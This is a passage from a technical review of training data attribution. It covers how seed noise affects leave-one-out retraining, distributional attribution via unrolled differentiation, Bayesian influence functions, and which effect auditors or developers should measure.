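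| Small convolutional | 500 photographs | Starting weights | 0.692 |
| Vision transformer with adapter | 150 digits | Batches only | 0.786 |
| Vision transformer with adapter | 500 photographs | Batches only | 0.777 |
| Small convolutional | 60,000 digits | Starting weights | 0.761 |

For most pairs of training and test examples, the noise hides any effect. With the starting weights fixed, almost all of the 150 digits had a consistent effect on every test image, but this doesn't show what happens in runs that start from other weights. When the starting weights varied, a minority of pairs still had low noise. Such pairs appeared in all the experiments with small convolutional networks, but almost none appeared with the vision transformer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for these pairs, but identifying them requires the repeated training that attribution methods are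 supposed to avoid.

The p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as literal probabilities. If no example had any effect, p-values from a well-calibrated test would average 0.5, so averages above 0.7 show that the test is miscalibrated. The test compares runs with matching seeds but measures noise across all pairs of runs, which makes the p-values too high. It also treats the 2,500 differences between 50 networks and 50 others as independent, which makes the p-values too low.

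Nguyen and colleagues also found that none of the approximate methods they tried, including influence functions, matched the average effect of retraining. The methods agreed better with the effect of one additional training step on the example, which supports Bae and colleagues' view that they measure a local change. On the same digits, one method based on the angle between two examples' gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for retraining. An attribution score can therefore be very stable across seeds even when the effect it is meant to estimate is not.

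### Predicting the distribution of retrained models

With only ten seeds, even a perfect method could appear to fail. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". They trained a network with about 34,000 weights to predict the strength of concrete, and compared predicted and actual outputs after removing single examples. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs, but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds.

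One proposal is that attribution should predict how removing a training example changes the whole distribution of trained models. One can compare the distributions with and without the example by their means, their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

A training example can change how much the output varies between runs without changing its mean. In the two-input model, suppose 99 examples have x₁ = x₂ = 1 and label 1, and the last has input (1, 0) and label 0.5. With enough training, every run ends at w = (0.5, 0.5). Without the last example, the output on (1, 0) still averages 0.5, but its standard deviation rises from zero to 0.07 if we draw the starting weights as before. The influence function predicts no effect, because the trained network fits every example exactly and all the gradients are zero.

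To predict the new distribution without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train networks with many seeds and estimate how each would have changed. They use unrolled differentiation, which follows a training run step by step and tracks the derivative r of the weights with respect to the removal of the example. For a single weight with curvature h, learning rate e and gradient g on the example, the average update is

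r → (1 − e h) r + e g/n

This settles at r = g/(n h), which is the influence function. In a flat direction h is zero, so the contributions of earlier steps to r never decay. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove more generally that if training converges to a local minimum and some further conditions hold, r approaches the influence function plus a part in the flat directions. This justifies influence functions without assuming a single minimum. On the concrete data, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the flat part made almost no difference to the outputs.

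They also removed a random tenth of the data 20 times, using 50 seeds for each removal, and ranked the removals by their effect. On the concrete data, the ranking by change in variance was almost unrelated to the ranking by change in mean. Only unrolled differentiation predicted the changes in variance well. Their other test used a digit classifier with about 570,000 weights, so it is unclear how well the approach works for large networks. Researchers have applied influence functions to language models with 52 billion weights, but shifting a distribution of such models would require training many of them first.

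### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian by sampling from the local posterior around one trained network. They record the losses on example k and test example z for each sample, and estimate

τ(k, z) ≈ Cov(ℓ(zₖ, w), ℓ(z, w))

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, removing k should raise the loss on z, by the same reasoning as for the susceptibilities in the previous section. In the one-weight example, the posterior for c has a variance of 1/100, and the covariance between c and the loss on the label of 3 is −0.02, which matches the influence function. More generally, when the local posterior is close to a narrow Gaussian, the leading term is the damped influence function, with the spring constant γ as the damping.

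To test the method, Kreer and colleagues retrained an image classifier with about 2 million weights on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. The method scored about as well as EK-FAC, a leading way to approximate the inverse Hessian. When they repeated the experiment with five seeds, the scores varied substantially, though the different methods' scores mostly rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples.

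The results for language models are weaker. In the Pythia-14M fine-tuning experiment, the Bayesian method scored 0.110 after a wide search over its settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for simply multiplying gradients. The Pythia-2.8B experiment checked only computing requirements and whether the results looked sensible. The Bayesian method linked words to their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries, though EK-FAC can reuse most of its computation for later queries. Nobody tested either method's predictions by retraining a model of that size.

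These samples come from a local posterior, so they don't show how much the effect varies between seeds. Kreer and colleagues expect the method to predict the results of retraining well if SGD approximates Bayesian inference, but that assumption holds only partly.

### The effect on one particular run

An auditor of a deployed model may reasonably care only about a training example's effect on that model. Unrolled differentiation comes closest to measuring this. It gives the sensitivity of the run's final weights to the example, with the starting weights and batches held fixed. It requires replaying the training run, or calculating the derivative during the original one, and storing an extra vector as large as the weights for each example or group. Bae and colleagues later developed a less demanding approximation. An auditor who has only the final weights and the training data can use a damped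 or Bayesian influence function to study the model's local response.

One could also repeat the run without the example, using the same seed and deterministic software. This gives the exact effect of removing the example from that run, but the result may not be useful. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, two unrelated runs typically differ by about 0.07. When training strongly amplifies small changes, removing almost any example could change the loss by that much, even if the example has no connection to the behaviour. The derivative from unrolled differentiation has a similar weakness, because it may be accurate only for changes much smaller than removing a whole example.

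A developer deciding whether to drop a data source before the next training run needs to know the source's average effect over runs. Whole sources usually shift the loss far more than single examples do, so retraining a few small models with and without the source may be enough to measure that effect.
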